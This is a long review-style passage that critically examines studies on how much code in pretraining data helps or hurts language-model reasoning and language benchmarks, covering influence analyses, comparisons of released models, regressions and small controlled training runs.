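Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each and ranked them by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving linear equations.

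The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question but almost never the answer to a reasoning question. For reasoning questions, they tended instead to show how to solve that type of problem, as in a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line from two points. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced others. Documents with a procedure for the slope, in code or in formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

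The team then compared the sources of the top documents with those of the pretraining data as a whole. Among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning questions, Stack Exchange was 50 times as common as in a random sample for the 7-billion-parameter model and 62 times as common for the 35-billion-parameter model. Stack Exchange must therefore make up less than about 1.6% of the pretraining documents. A collection of mathematics and trivia was 24 and 21 times as common, respectively. Other code was about twice as common as in a random sample for reasoning questions, but about half as common for factual questions at similar ranks.

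The contrast between Stack Exchange and other code suggests that mixed code and text matters more for reasoning than pure code, at least per document. This is consistent with the Cohere experiment in which code-adjacent data outperformed plain programming files.

However, the documents at the other end of the ranking, which made the right answers less likely, also came disproportionately from Stack Exchange and other code. Code therefore strongly affects these answers, but the ranking doesn't establish that it helps on balance. Code was also overrepresented for control questions that look like reasoning questions but need no reasoning, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. Some of the influence may therefore come from a shared format or topic.

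The method also approximates H for only part of each layer, leaving out attention, the part that relates tokens to one another. It samples only a small part of the pretraining data. Every reasoning question is mathematical, so the study provides little evidence about performance on HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to fine-tuning data in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 code examples, then estimated each example's influence on correct answers to GSM8K and MBPP. Mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics answers, but many code examples also ranked fairly high. In a second model, trained on longer chains of reasoning, the most influential tokens were natural-language logical connectors for mathematics and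 syntax markers for coding. This is some evidence that code helps mathematics more through the reasoning written around it than through its syntax.

Kou and colleagues tested one practical conclusion by training a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems and easier code problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 10% to 20%, or from three to six of the 30 questions. Its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8% to 35.3%, a gain of about six problems. They looked only at examples with positive influence, so their analysis couldn't have detected code that hurt mathematics, the effect Zhao and colleagues reported.

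Neither influence study gives a reason to raise or lower the code share, because the formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in one document's weight, while moving from 10% to 25% code changes billions of tokens at once. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make this point about influence estimates in general in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, noting that a document that helped a model acquire a skill may add little once the model has it. They cite an experiment that traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them cut it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

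## Evidence from models already released

Training a new model for every code share is expensive, so most of the experiments so far used small models. Comparing models that developers have already released costs little and covers sizes that few research groups could afford to train. Hundreds are available, some with 70 billion parameters or more. However, they rarely differ only in their code share.

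### The conjecture about GPT-3.5

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published their conjecture about GPT-3.5 in a blog post, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. They tried to work out which step in OpenAI's training gave its models each of their abilities, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia, with no code, and it could not reason in steps. A later version, text-davinci-001, had also learned to follow instructions, but it was bad at step-by-step reasoning. The first version that reasoned well in steps was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had very likely trained on both text and code. Instruction tuning alone therefore didn't seem to explain the ability, which left code as the main suspected cause.

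The post adds circumstantial evidence. Google's PaLM could reason step by step, and 5% of its training data was code (the post gives 8% elsewhere). OpenAI collected 159 gigabytes of code for its Codex model, equal to 28% of the size of GPT-3's training data. If OpenAI had simply added this code to GPT-3's data, code would have made up 22% of the total.

This comparison is weak evidence about code because code-davinci-002 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Its training data ran to 2021 instead of 2019, it could read four times as much text at once, and Fu and colleagues thought it very likely that OpenAI had built it on a different base model. They wrote that there was no hard evidence that training on code had improved its reasoning. They suggested comparing an early OpenAI code model with Google's T5 and Flan-T5, which have similar sizes and training text, but did not do this themselves.

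### A model trained on text and code against text-only models

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly. They trained CodePanGu, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, on about 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two text-only models that another team had already trained, one of the same size and one with 13 billion parameters.

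| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic exam questions | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| JEC-QA (Chinese legal exam) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| ScienceQA | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| CosQA (does this code answer the question?) | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| MBPP (similarity to a reference program) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

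The team concluded that code improves general reasoning, and that adding code may sometimes do more than making the model bigger.

Petty and colleagues point out that the models trained on different amounts of data. The text-only models trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and CodePanGu on about 42 billion, 58% more. If the extra tokens were all code, the code share was about 37%. This added-code design lacks a text-only model trained for equally long, so the gains could come from longer training. The models also differ in number of attention heads and optimizer settings.

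Ma and colleagues also report that they gathered new text from the same kinds of sources instead of reusing the original text. They used a different tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 130,044 entries instead of 40,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so the gap in training data may be wider than the gap in token counts.

The gains on the four general tests are small as well. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, so the test apparently has 22 questions. CodePanGu got nine right and the smaller text-only model got eight. The E-KAR scores are consistent with a test of 335 questions. CodePanGu got 13 more right, a gain of 3.9 points when each score has a standard error of about 2.6. The gain on ScienceQA is 0.1 points. All four differences favor code, which is some evidence that it helps, but none is convincing alone.

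On JEC-QA and ScienceQA, the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the text-only model a fifth of its size. If a fivefold increase in size doesn't improve scores on a test, beating the larger model on it doesn't show that code helps more than size.

CodePanGu also did slightly better than the text-only model of the same size when the team added a chain of reasoning to each question, scoring 70.3 against 68.8 on ScienceQA and 72.8 against 69.6 on E-KAR. But the reasoning came with the test, so these scores measure how well a model uses an explanation it is given, while Fu and colleagues' conjecture was about models that write their own.

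Scores fell on three of the four other tasks the team tried, although the paper's abstract describes the gains as coming "almost without negative transfer on other tasks". On DuReader, where the model extracts an answer from a document, the score for partial overlap with the right answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7.

CodePanGu's reasoning advantage also didn't last. When the team tuned both smaller models on instructions that included code, CodePanGu was one point ahead on JEC-QA, level on the logic test and about 1.5 points behind on ScienceQA and E-KAR. In the Cohere experiments, the text-only model similarly caught up once the cooldown added some code and instruction examples.

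### Keeping track of boxes

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) studied entity tracking in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. Entity tracking means following how things change over the course of a text, such as which ingredients are in which bowl in a recipe. Kim and Schuster had earlier found that GPT-3.5 could do this and GPT-3 could not. They suspected that training on code was the reason, because writing a correct program requires keeping track of the values of variables.

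Their test describes seven boxes and what is in each. Up to twelve operations follow, such as moving an object from one box to another, and the model then has to state what every box contains. The results need to be split by how many operations affected each box, because a model can get an untouched box right by copying the first description. Llama 7B, for example, was right 98% of the time about untouched boxes and only 4% of the time about the others.

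To isolate the effect of code, the team compared released models with versions of the same models trained further on code. They used three sizes of Llama 2 with the matching Code Llama models, and one pair each from the DeepSeek and Gemma families. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were consistently better at the cases that required tracking. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B, and on the harder cases neither version of either model beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned together with the box.

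Further training on mathematics raised scores much less than further training on code. On the cases that required tracking, the score of a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model rose from 45.5 to 47.9 after further training on mathematics.

These pairs are a much closer match than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but the code versions again trained for longer. Code Llama trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion more than its base model. Nobody trained Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of text to see whether that would also help. We also can't find the best share of code from these pairs, because each compares only two shares. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 4.5% of them code. If the additional 500 billion tokens were all code, Code Llama's overall share was about 24%, but the extra code all came at the end of training.

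The boxes test may favor models trained on code. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that it is closer to running a program than to reading. They wrote short stories in which characters move objects around, and asked where an object ended up. People choosing among possible answers were right 79.3% of the time. The Pythia models, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, scored 53.5% at 70 million parameters, reached human level at 410 million, and scored 89.6% at 12 billion.

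So a model doesn't need trillions of tokens of code to follow a simple story. But EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, which includes code from GitHub, and the result therefore doesn't show whether a small amount of code matters.

### A null result from psychology experiments

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) is the most prominent study of released models to find no benefit from code. It tested 35 models on seven experiments from cognitive psychology, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with different average payouts. It then used a regression to predict each model's average performance from its features, accounting for some models being tuned versions of others. Larger models did better, but training on code made no substantial difference.

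This null result is weak because the study classified only three models as trained on code, the Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. It included the corresponding Llama 2 models for only the two smaller ones, so its estimate of the effect of code depends mostly on two pairs of models.

The column records whether a developer fine-tuned the model on code, not whether the pretraining data contained any. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the models that inspired the conjecture, are marked "No", although Fu and colleagues describe them as descendants of code-davinci-002. A regression on this column therefore can't show whether code in pretraining helps.

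### A regression over 92 models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Emmy Liu and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, March 2025) treats code as a percentage of the pretraining data instead of a yes-or-no label. Two of the most specific estimates of the best share of code, 8% and 15–25%, come from this paper.

The team collected 92 pretrained models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, leaving out fine-tuned models and mixtures of experts. For each model, they recorded design choices, such as the number of layers, and whatever the developer had published about the training data, including the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works and academic papers. They then trained a separate regression for each benchmark to predict a model's score from these features.

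The regressions use decision trees, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 5 billion parameters and whether its code share is above 20%, and predict a score for each resulting group. The method, XGBoost, adds together 50 or 100 small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. Trees can represent almost any curve, including one with a peak in the middle, but the predictions change in steps, and the steps can only fall between code shares that released models have.

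The team started with two features, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and kept adding whichever feature reduced the prediction error most. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual scores of models left out of the fitting.

| Benchmark | Error with size and tokens only | Error with selected features | Code share selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
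| HellaSwag | 3.93 | 3.18 | Yes |
| WinoGrande | 3.39 | 3.09 | Yes |
| ARC, harder half | 4.36 | 3.67 | Yes |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 | Yes |
| HumanEval | 8.08 | 6.93 | Yes |
| GSM8K | 6.04 | 5.10 | No |

Code share was among the selected features in 7 of 13 settings. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was selected when the prompt contained no worked examples but not when it contained five, so the selection seems somewhat unstable.

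The errors are also large compared with the effects of code share. The gain from 25% code in the Cohere sweep was about 1.7 points, while the regression's predictions for the harder half of ARC are off by 3.7 points on average. Averaging over many models can reveal an effect smaller than the typical error, but only if nothing else that affects scores varies with the code share.

### Shapley values

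A collection of 100 trees is hard to interpret, so the team used Shapley values to find out how each feature affects the predictions. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who cooperated to earn it. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for one model and the average prediction.

Suppose that a regression has only two features, size and code share, and that its average prediction for HellaSwag is 60. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For a large model with a lot of code, it makes these predictions:

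| What the regression knows | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 60 |
| Only that the model is large | 72 |
| Only that the code share is high | 55 |
| Both | 66 |

If we reveal the size first, it adds 12 points, and the code share then subtracts 6. If we reveal the code share first, it subtracts 5 points, and the size then adds 11. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so it is +11.5 for size and −5.5 for code share. These sum to 6, the difference between 66 and 60.

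In general, if v(S) is the prediction when the regression knows only the features in the set S, then

Shapley value of feature i = average over all orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

With many features, there are too many orders to go through one by one, so the usual software uses shortcuts that exploit the structure of the trees.

Plotting this value against code share for every model gives a curve. On HumanEval the value rises with code share, and models with more than 20–25% code get a boost. On LAMBADA, which the team presents as typical of the language tests, these models get a penalty. The team found the same negative association with code share on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the harder half of ARC.

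A Shapley value explains only the regression's predictions. In the example, −5.5 means that a large amount of code in a model's pretraining data lowers the regression's predicted HellaSwag score by 5.5. Code may hurt performance on HellaSwag, or the code-heavy models in the data may have something else in common that lowers their scores.

### Estimating mixtures that developers don't publish

Many developers publish little or nothing about their training data, so the database has many gaps. The team tried to estimate what each model had trained on from the text it writes. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model, prompting it with only the marker for the start of a document. In principle, a model that has learned its training data well should produce code about as often as code appeared in training. The language model GPT-4o-mini sorted the texts into categories such as web text,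 code and books. A human who labeled a sample of training documents agreed with GPT-4o-mini 86% of the time.

The method's estimates correlated with the published shares at 0.92 for web text but only 0.68 for code, so the code estimates account for less than half of the variation in published code shares. The models in this check came from just three training collections, so there were very few different code shares to compare.

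The classifier was also instructed to count a document as code if it contained any programming at all, including Stack Overflow-style discussions and documentation about settings files. Developers who publish a code share often use narrower definitions.

The team added the estimates to the database as separate features instead of using them to fill in the missing figures, and the regressions never selected the estimated amount of code. The conclusions about code therefore depend on the shares that developers published, which makes the conclusions more reliable but bases them on fewer than 92 models.

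### Two figures for two questions

According to the section on the confirmatory experiments, around 8% code is best for natural-language tasks alone, and 15–25% may be best for a developer who wants to balance those tasks with coding. HumanEval was the study's only coding benchmark.

The 15–25% range is the team's judgment of where the gains on HumanEval and the losses on language tests seem to balance, not a calculation with explicit weights. As in the toy formula from earlier, the best share is higher when coding counts for more, so a developer with different priorities would choose a different share.

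The related-work section of *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* says that code improves natural-language reasoning at moderate proportions, with an "optimal ratio 15-25%", and wrongly presents this as a refinement of Aryabumi and colleagues' 25%. Their 25% was an estimate for reasoning, for which the comparable figure in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* is 8%. The section therefore makes the two studies appear to roughly agree, although the new estimate for language tasks is about a third of the old one.

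The paper doesn't explain how the team arrived at 8%. The mix of models may have influenced the figure, because 22 of the 92 come from EleutherAI, which trained them on the Pile, and GitHub makes up about 8% of the Pile. The figure could still be right, but the regressions have by far the most data at that share and much less at nearby ones, such as 3% or 12%.

### The confirmatory runs

Because a regression can't establish cause, Liu and colleagues trained four models to check the result. Each had 460 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text and code. The models differed only in their code share. Models this small score poorly on most tests, so the team measured the loss on the correct answers, where lower is better, instead of accuracy.

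| Code share | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | ARC, harder half | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.406 | 3.944 | 3.620 | 2.300 | 1.533 |
| 20% | 3.419 | 3.989 | 3.685 | 2.293 | 1.350 |
| 25% | 3.426 | 3.966 | 3.651 | 2.295 | 1.331 |
| 30% | 3.426 | 3.967 | 3.967 | 2.295 | 1.331 |

The team says these runs largely validated the predictions. The runs do support part of the 15–25% figure. Raising the code share from 10% to 20% lowered the HumanEval loss by 0.183, and raising it from 20% to 25% lowered it by only 0.019. Most of the benefit for coding seems to come from raising the share to about 20%.

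But the runs can't confirm the 8% figure, because the team didn't train a model with less than 10% code. The 10% model did best on all three language tests, which is what we would expect if the best share were 8%, 3% or zero. Without a text-only baseline, the runs don't show that code helps with language at all. Each run took about six hours on one machine with eight GPUs, so training models with 8% code and no code would have taken about twelve more hours.

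The differences on the language tests are also tiny. On LAMBADA, the loss rises from 3.406 to 3.426 as the code share triples, so the typical probability the model gives each token of the correct last word falls from 3.32% to 3.25%. On WinoGrande and ARC, the loss is higher at 20% code than at 25%, so it doesn't rise steadily with code share, and the differences may just be noise. The published settings list a single random seed, 42, so we can't tell how much two runs with the same mixture would differ.

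The last row also seems to contain errors. The ARC loss at 30% code, 3.967, is identical to the WinoGrande loss in the same row and 0.316 higher than the ARC loss at 25%. The other three ARC values are within 0.065 of one another, so 3.967 is probably a copying mistake. The losses on LAMBADA, HumanEval and GSM8K are also the same at 25% and 30%, to three decimal places, which is unlikely for two models trained on different data. It would be safer to use only the other three rows until someone checks this one.

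All four models were also at an early stage of training. The team scheduled the learning rate to fall over 100 billion tokens but stopped training after 10 billion, when the rate had dropped by only about 2%. Models improve a good deal as the learning rate falls, so a small advantage for one mixture at this point might not last to the end of training.

### Code share, date and purpose

The larger problem is that a released model's code share is related to when and why its developer built it, and the database has no column for either.

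Some of the models with the highest code shares are coding models, including PolyCoder, CrystalCoder, and seven CodeGen models that Salesforce trained on programming languages. Their developers wanted them to write good programs and had little reason to care about HellaSwag. These models should do worse on language tests, partly because code replaced text in their training data and partly because their developers put less effort into choosing the text. The regression can't separate these two causes.

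Release date has the opposite effect. Llama 3, released the year after Llama 2, has almost four times its code share. It is also better at almost everything, but Meta changed much more than the code share between the two. If newer general-purpose models tend to have more code, a regression that omits release date will attribute some of the gains from other changes to code. Some of the features, such as the type of layer normalization, partly track date because architectural fashions change, but they are a poor substitute for it.

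Together, these two effects could produce a peak even if code had no effect on language ability. In an invented example, older general models have 5% code and score 50, newer ones have 17% and score 58, and coding models have 80% and score 42. The score peaks at 17%, but possibly only because the newer models were trained on cleaner text. A regression that controls for the number of parameters and training tokens would still find the peak.

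Released models may also be a biased sample. A developer who tries 40% code and gets a disappointing general-purpose model will probably not publish it. The team checked for publication bias in architectural choices, such as the type of positional embedding, but not in the training mixture. They acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that models with more than 50 billion parameters are scarce; the list includes six.

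Still, the regression is a useful check on the experiments because it covers models from many developers, most of them trained for far longer than the confirmatory runs. In the regression, language scores tend to be lower when code makes up more than about a quarter of the data. That fits the drop Hugging Face saw at 25% code and the losses Zhao and colleagues found with pure code, but it is harder to reconcile with the Cohere sweep, where reasoning performance held at code shares up to 75%. The evidence is much weaker below a quarter, where the differences are small, although developers most need guidance there, for example in choosing between 8% and 20%.

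The database contains one set of models that seem to differ only in code share. The team itself trained these five 220-million-parameter models, on 0%, 20%, 60%, 80% and 100% code, and included them among the 92, but the paper doesn't report their scores separately.

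## How the answer changes with benchmark and model size

The regression over released models gave opposite results for coding and language tests. Results also differ among language tests, and the best code share may change as models grow. Fan and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university EPFL, examined both questions in a February 2026 study.

### Twenty benchmarks at two model sizes

They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures. The mixtures combine three collections of web text with three sets of proportions:

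| Configuration | Web text | Code | Curated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 25% | 45% | 30% |

The team then fine-tuned every model on a public set of instructions and answers. They tested the models before and after this step on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks, none of which requires writing code. The four groups of benchmarks cover commonsense, science, natural-language inference (whether one statement follows from another) and semantic understanding (for example, whether two questions mean the same thing).

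It isn't clear how long the models trained. The main text gives 12 billion tokens for the small model and 52 billion for the large one, about 50 per parameter in each case. The settings table gives 200,000 steps of 256 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. That is 210 billion tokens for each model, or 874 per parameter for the small one and 210 for the large one. The difference matters because a model with hundreds of tokens per parameter should lose less when code displaces text.

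The team reports that, after pretraining, the correlation between code share and commonsense accuracy was −0.86 at 240 million parameters and −0.98 at 1 billion. After fine-tuning, it was −0.78 for the smaller model. For science, the correlation after fine-tuning was 0.73 at 1 billion parameters.

Individual benchmarks varied a lot within these groups:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation at 240 million | Correlation at 1 billion |
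|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Continuing a description | −0.94 | −0.94 or −0.80 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | | −0.77 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | | 0.51 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | | 0.35 |
| CommonsenseQA | General commonsense | | 0.24 |
| MNLI | Inference between sentences | 0.12 | −0.68 |
| QNLI | Inference from a passage | | −0.53 |
| RTE | Inference between sentences | 0.00 | 0.25 |

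The paper reports two correlations for HellaSwag at 1 billion parameters, −0.94 in the text and −0.80 in a figure caption. The caption assigns −0.94 to the smaller model, so the text probably has the wrong model size. Both correlations are strongly negative.

Fan and colleagues suggest that code hurts physical reasoning because programs don't describe the physical world, and that it may help with more abstract reasoning, such as reasoning about people. They also warn against extrapolating from small models, because the correlation on MNLI changed sign as the models grew.

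The MNLI result is probably weaker evidence than it seems. At 1 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models averaged 43% to 44% on the inference group, where guessing would score about 42% on the usual versions of the four tests. They averaged 52% to 53% on the semantic group, where guessing would score 50%. The models had learned almost nothing that these tests measure, so there was little skill for code to improve or damage. They did much better than guessing on commonsense (about 51%, against 40%) and science (about 55%, against 25%), so the correlations for those two groups deserve more weight.

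### Three shares that move together

In this design, every 10-point increase in code comes with a 10-point increase in curated material and a 20-point drop in web text. Accuracy therefore has exactly the same correlation with the curated share as with the code share, and the opposite correlation with the web share. For example, commonsense accuracy's correlation of −0.98 with code is the same finding as its correlation of +0.98 with web text.

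The second explanation seems at least as plausible. The mixture with the most code has only 25% web text, and HellaSwag and PIQA test knowledge of everyday activities, which people write about on the web. To separate the effects, the team would have needed mixtures in which code replaced web text while the curated share stayed fixed. Some of the curated material may also be code, since one description of it includes GitHub, though another lists books instead.

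It is also unclear how many points each correlation rests on. If the team first averaged the scores at each code share, there are only three. With three points, pure noise would produce a correlation of at least 0.98, in either direction, about 13% of the time, and of at least 0.86 about 34% of the time. If the team used all nine mixtures, a correlation stronger than about 0.67 would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the commonsense results are well beyond that. The positive correlations for SocialIQA, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA are too weak to rule out chance in either case. There is decent evidence that the code-heavy mixtures did worse on HellaSwag, but very little that they did better on social reasoning.

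None of these figures measures the size of an effect, but if the correlation of −0.98 covers all nine mixtures, we can estimate a minimum size. At 1 billion parameters, switching from RefinedWeb to FineWeb-Edu (two of the web collections) changed commonsense accuracy by 0.7 points. A correlation of −0.98 leaves only 4% of the variance in accuracy for everything except the code share, including the choice of web collection. For a 0.7-point difference to fit within that 4%, accuracy must have fallen by at least about three points as the code share rose from 25% to 45%. If the correlation covers only three averages, this calculation doesn't work.

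### Whether the ranking survives fine-tuning

For each benchmark, Fan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between mixtures' scores after pretraining and their scores after fine-tuning. On HellaSwag it was 0.99 at both model sizes, so the best mixture before fine-tuning was almost certainly still among the best afterwards. On the harder half of ARC it was 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one.

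WinoGrande was much less reliable, with correlations of −0.31 and 0.32. At 240 million parameters, mixtures that scored higher on it after pretraining tended to score slightly lower after fine-tuning. A developer who chose a code share by testing small pretrained models on WinoGrande could therefore have picked the wrong one for the fine-tuned model.

The team suggests that more code may improve calibration, meaning that a model is more confident where it is more accurate. At 1 billion parameters, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on the inference benchmarks was −0.32 at 25% code, −0.64 at 35% and 0.26 at 45%. Each figure comes from only four benchmarks, and the correlation fell before it rose, so noise is the more likely explanation.

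### The same benchmarks across studies

The table shows the direction of the effect each study found on seven kinds of test. For studies that compared only two conditions, the direction is for the model with code relative to the model without.

| Test | Study | Code shares compared | Effect of more code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 4.2 billion parameters | 0% to 90% | Small decline to 50%, then a large one |
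| | The same study, 2.8 billion parameters | 0% to 50% | Falls |
| | Fan and colleagues | 25% to 45% | Falls |
| | Zhao and colleagues | None or one undisclosed share | Lower |
| | *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, regression | Shares in released models | Lower at high shares |
| PIQA | Fan and colleagues | 25% to 45% | Falls |
| | Zhao and colleagues | None or one undisclosed share | Lower, with one tie |
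| WinoGrande | *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, regression | Shares in released models | Lower at high shares |
| | *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, training runs | 10% to 30% | Best at 10%, no steady trend |
| ARC, harder half | Fan and colleagues | 25% to 45% | Rises |
| | Zhao and colleagues | None or one undisclosed share | Lower |
| | *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, training runs | 10% to 25% | Best at 10%, no steady trend |
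| Arithmetic with bare numbers | Petty and colleagues, fixed budget | 0% to 90% | Rises to 40–50%, then falls |
| | Petty and colleagues, added code | 0% to 50% | Rises |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | Aryabumi and colleagues | None or some at every stage | Higher, from 2.9% to 4.1% |
| | Zhao and colleagues | None or one undisclosed share | Mixed |
| | *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, training runs | 10% to 30% | Almost no change |
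| Factual recall | Aryabumi and colleagues | 0% to 100% | Falls |
| | Petty and colleagues, both designs | 0% to 90%, 0% to 50% | Falls |

The results are most consistent on HellaSwag and factual recall, where no study found that code helped, even though the studies used different data and model sizes. Code most clearly helps with arithmetic on bare numbers, but it doesn't reliably help with word problems.

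The studies disagree mainly on ARC, which tests science. Fan and colleagues saw ARC scores rise on mixtures with more code, but those mixtures also had three times as much Wikipedia, scientific papers and similar curated text. Scores fell when Zhao and colleagues added code without adding curated text. The curated text is therefore a better explanation for the rise than the code.

### How the average moves the optimum

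Because of these differences, the code share that looks best can depend on the benchmarks chosen. The four training runs in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* are a real example. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) for the three runs whose figures look reliable.

| Code share | Three language tests | Three language tests and HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.657 | 3.126 |
| 20% | 3.698 | 3.111 |
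| 25% | 3.681 | 3.094 |

On the language tests alone, 10% code is best. Adding one coding benchmark, HumanEval, makes 25% best, although the models and the data are the same. 25% would still be best if HumanEval had less than a quarter of the weight. The 25% model scored 0.024 lower than the 10% model on the language tests and 0.202 higher on HumanEval, so it has the higher average whenever HumanEval counts for more than about 11% of that average, or roughly one benchmark in nine.

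The choice of benchmarks can change which code share looks best even when none of them test coding. The reasoning average in the Cohere sweep includes HellaSwag and PIQA, which correlated negatively with code at 1 billion parameters in Fan and colleagues' results, and SocialIQA and BoolQ, which correlated positively. If those correlations reflected real effects, HellaSwag and PIQA alone would favor less code than SocialIQA and BoolQ, and the published 25% would depend partly on how many tests of each kind the average includes.

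### The 2.8-billion-parameter models

Model size could raise or lower the best share of code. Code may crowd out fewer facts in a larger model, but a larger model also has more left to learn from each token of text.

Aryabumi and colleagues repeated their staged and constant recipes with 2.8 billion parameters, six times the size of the models in the sweep, but didn't repeat the sweep itself. The compute required may be one reason. A run of 200 billion tokens took 13,824 chip-hours at this size, so six models would have taken about 83,000, compared with 28,000 for the smaller ones.

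The paper's text gives the gains from scaling as percentages. Applying them to the raw scores of the smaller models gives approximate reasoning scores for the larger ones:

| Recipe | Code share, whole run | Reasoning, 470 million | Gain from scaling | Reasoning, 2.8 billion (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half code throughout | 50% | 51.8 | 5.2% | 54.5 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 30% | 53.0 | 5.3% | 55.8 |
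| All code, then mostly text | 55% | 53.3 | 9.2% | 58.2 |

The three recipes ranked in the same order at the larger size, and the one that starts with all code widened its lead over the one that is half code throughout from 1.5 points to 3.7. This is some evidence that a code-heavy start doesn't harm reasoning in larger models. It doesn't show whether the gain from code over no code grew or shrank, because the discussion of the larger models gives no text-only score.

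The team concludes that the trade-off between language and coding grows with model size. Measured in points, it does. On coding, the recipe with half code throughout beat the one that switches from half code to mostly text by about 4 points at the smaller size and about 10 at the larger one. But the switch lowered the coding score by nearly the same proportion at both sizes, 47% at the smaller and 46% at the larger. For the recipe that starts with all code, the relative loss fell from 54% to 43%.

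World-knowledge scores nearly tripled in all three recipes, a much larger change than in reasoning scores. In the sweep, 25% code raised the raw average of the two by about 0.7 points. If code had the same relative effects on both at 2.8 billion parameters, the higher knowledge scores would cut that gain to about 0.4 points. The best code share for the combined average could therefore fall as models grow, even if code's relative effects did not change.

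### Losses from code at 1 billion and 5 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues trained two dense models, with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when its training data included pure code.

| Test | 1 billion | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| ARC, easier half | −13.4 | −3.9 |
| ARC, harder half | −7.8 | −2.7 |
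| HellaSwag | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| PIQA | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | −2.8 | −7.4 |
| HumanEval | +22.0 | +23.8 |

The losses on knowledge and science shrank by about two thirds as the model grew, which fits the idea that code crowds out facts in small models. The loss on HellaSwag hardly changed, and the loss on competition mathematics more than doubled.

Each condition has only one run, and the smaller model's scores look odd. When trained with code, it scored 34.0 on the easier half of ARC, only nine points above guessing, but did reasonably well on HellaSwag. One bad run could explain all three large losses in its column. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that code does less harm in larger models.

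### The largest model in each study

Experiments on the code share have mostly used models far smaller than the largest released ones.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 353 to 706 |
| *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, training runs | 460 million | 22 |
| Aryabumi and colleagues, sweep | 470 million | 426 |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 billion | 52 or 210 |
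| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | About 120 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | 16 |
| Aryabumi and colleagues, staged recipes | 2.8 billion | 143 |
| Hugging Face, mixture tests for *SmolLM3* | 3 billion | 17 to 33 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 4.2 billion | 20 |
| Zhao and colleagues, dense models | 5 billion | Perhaps 40 |

Zhao and colleagues' main model is larger than their dense models. It has roughly 16 billion parameters if its 64 experts are the same size as those in the 16-expert version.

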